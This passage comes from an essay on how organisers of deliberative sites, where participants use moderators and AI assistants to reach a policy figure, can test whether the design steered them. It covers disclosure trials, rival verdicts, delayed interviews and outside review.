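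In a follow-up survey, respondents approved less if the decision-makers held different moral or political views from their own. They also approved much less when "benevolent AIs" replaced wise and benevolent humans in an otherwise identical description. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe conclude that people do not judge a mechanism separately from its outcome and the people who run it. The respondents were judging hypothetical cases and were not a representative sample of the country, and people tend to agree with survey statements. They might withdraw their approval more easily if a real verdict cost them money.

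An approval rating for a protected site would therefore mix people's opinions of the process with their opinions of the designers and the result. People might approve of a site because it recommended a comfortable 1 per cent, or disapprove because participants had used AI assistants. Neither rating would show whether anyone had steered the participants.

Organisers can measure part of this problem. They could give reviewers the same account of the site, ask half to suppose that it recommended 1 per cent and half to suppose 10, and record which figure each reviewer favours. If 70 per cent of those who favour a low figure approve of the process when it leads to 1 per cent, but only 45 per cent do when it leads to 10, the 25-point gap comes from the outcome, since the process was the same.

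### A protocol for questioning people

A useful protocol would combine disclosure, rival verdicts, a delayed interview and outside review. To see what changed each participant's view, organisers should record it privately on arrival, on the last day and after each later step, rather than rely on participants' memories. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, when people had accepted a false version of their earlier answer, they later misremembered the original in the false direction 68 per cent of the time.

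After the last day, organisers would disclose the design to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and to the rest some weeks later. They should explain who funded the site, what the designers believed, how they instructed the moderators and assistants, and which alternatives they rejected. If the figure for the informed half falls from 6 to 5 per cent while the figure for the others stays at 6, disclosure lowered it by 1 point. The comparison could reveal an influence that people reject once they know about it.

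A fall in the average verdict after disclosure does not prove steering, however, because learning that the designers had opinions may make people suspicious of good arguments too. Nor does an unchanged average rule steering out. Strandberg and colleagues took their last measure of opinions before revealing their trick, so their results do not show whether an explanation would have undone the effect. Organisers could test this in a small trial by using disclosure with both a deliberately slanted version and a clean one. Suppose the slant raises the average verdict by 4 points, and disclosure lowers it by 3 points in the slanted version and by 1 in the clean one. Disclosure has then removed about 2 of the slant's 4 points, leaving about half of its effect.

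Next, participants would encounter the conclusions of rival environments. Those from Team A's site might meet people from Team B's who arrived with similar values but reached a different figure. This can reveal arguments and facts that one site left out, but not those that both left out, and a clever speaker from Team B could introduce a new slant. Landes and colleagues' results suggest that people might also move towards a rival figure just because somebody recommends it. Organisers should therefore present the arguments first and the figure later, and ask for participants' views after each.

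The delayed interview should take place after participants return to ordinary life, perhaps at one month and again at a year. It can detect effects that depend on daily contact with a moderator, an assistant or friends at the site. Interviewers should ask for a number before asking for reasons, because explaining a view can strengthen it.

Organisers also need to interview a comparison group that never attended, since some people will change their minds between interviews anyway. Even then, participants may return to their original figure either because the site's pressure has worn off or because the pressure of household bills has returned. A view that lasts could still have begun with steering and become a habit.

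Finally, people who did not take part would review the site. They should see the briefing, transcripts, assistants' instructions and rejected drafts before they learn the verdict, and use AI that the designers did not supply. Reviewers can find broken rules, one-sided materials and pressure that participants had come to see as normal. They may miss a tone of voice that the transcripts did not record, and they will probably miss any assumption they share with the designers. Organisers should therefore recruit some reviewers from groups that objected to the site before it opened.
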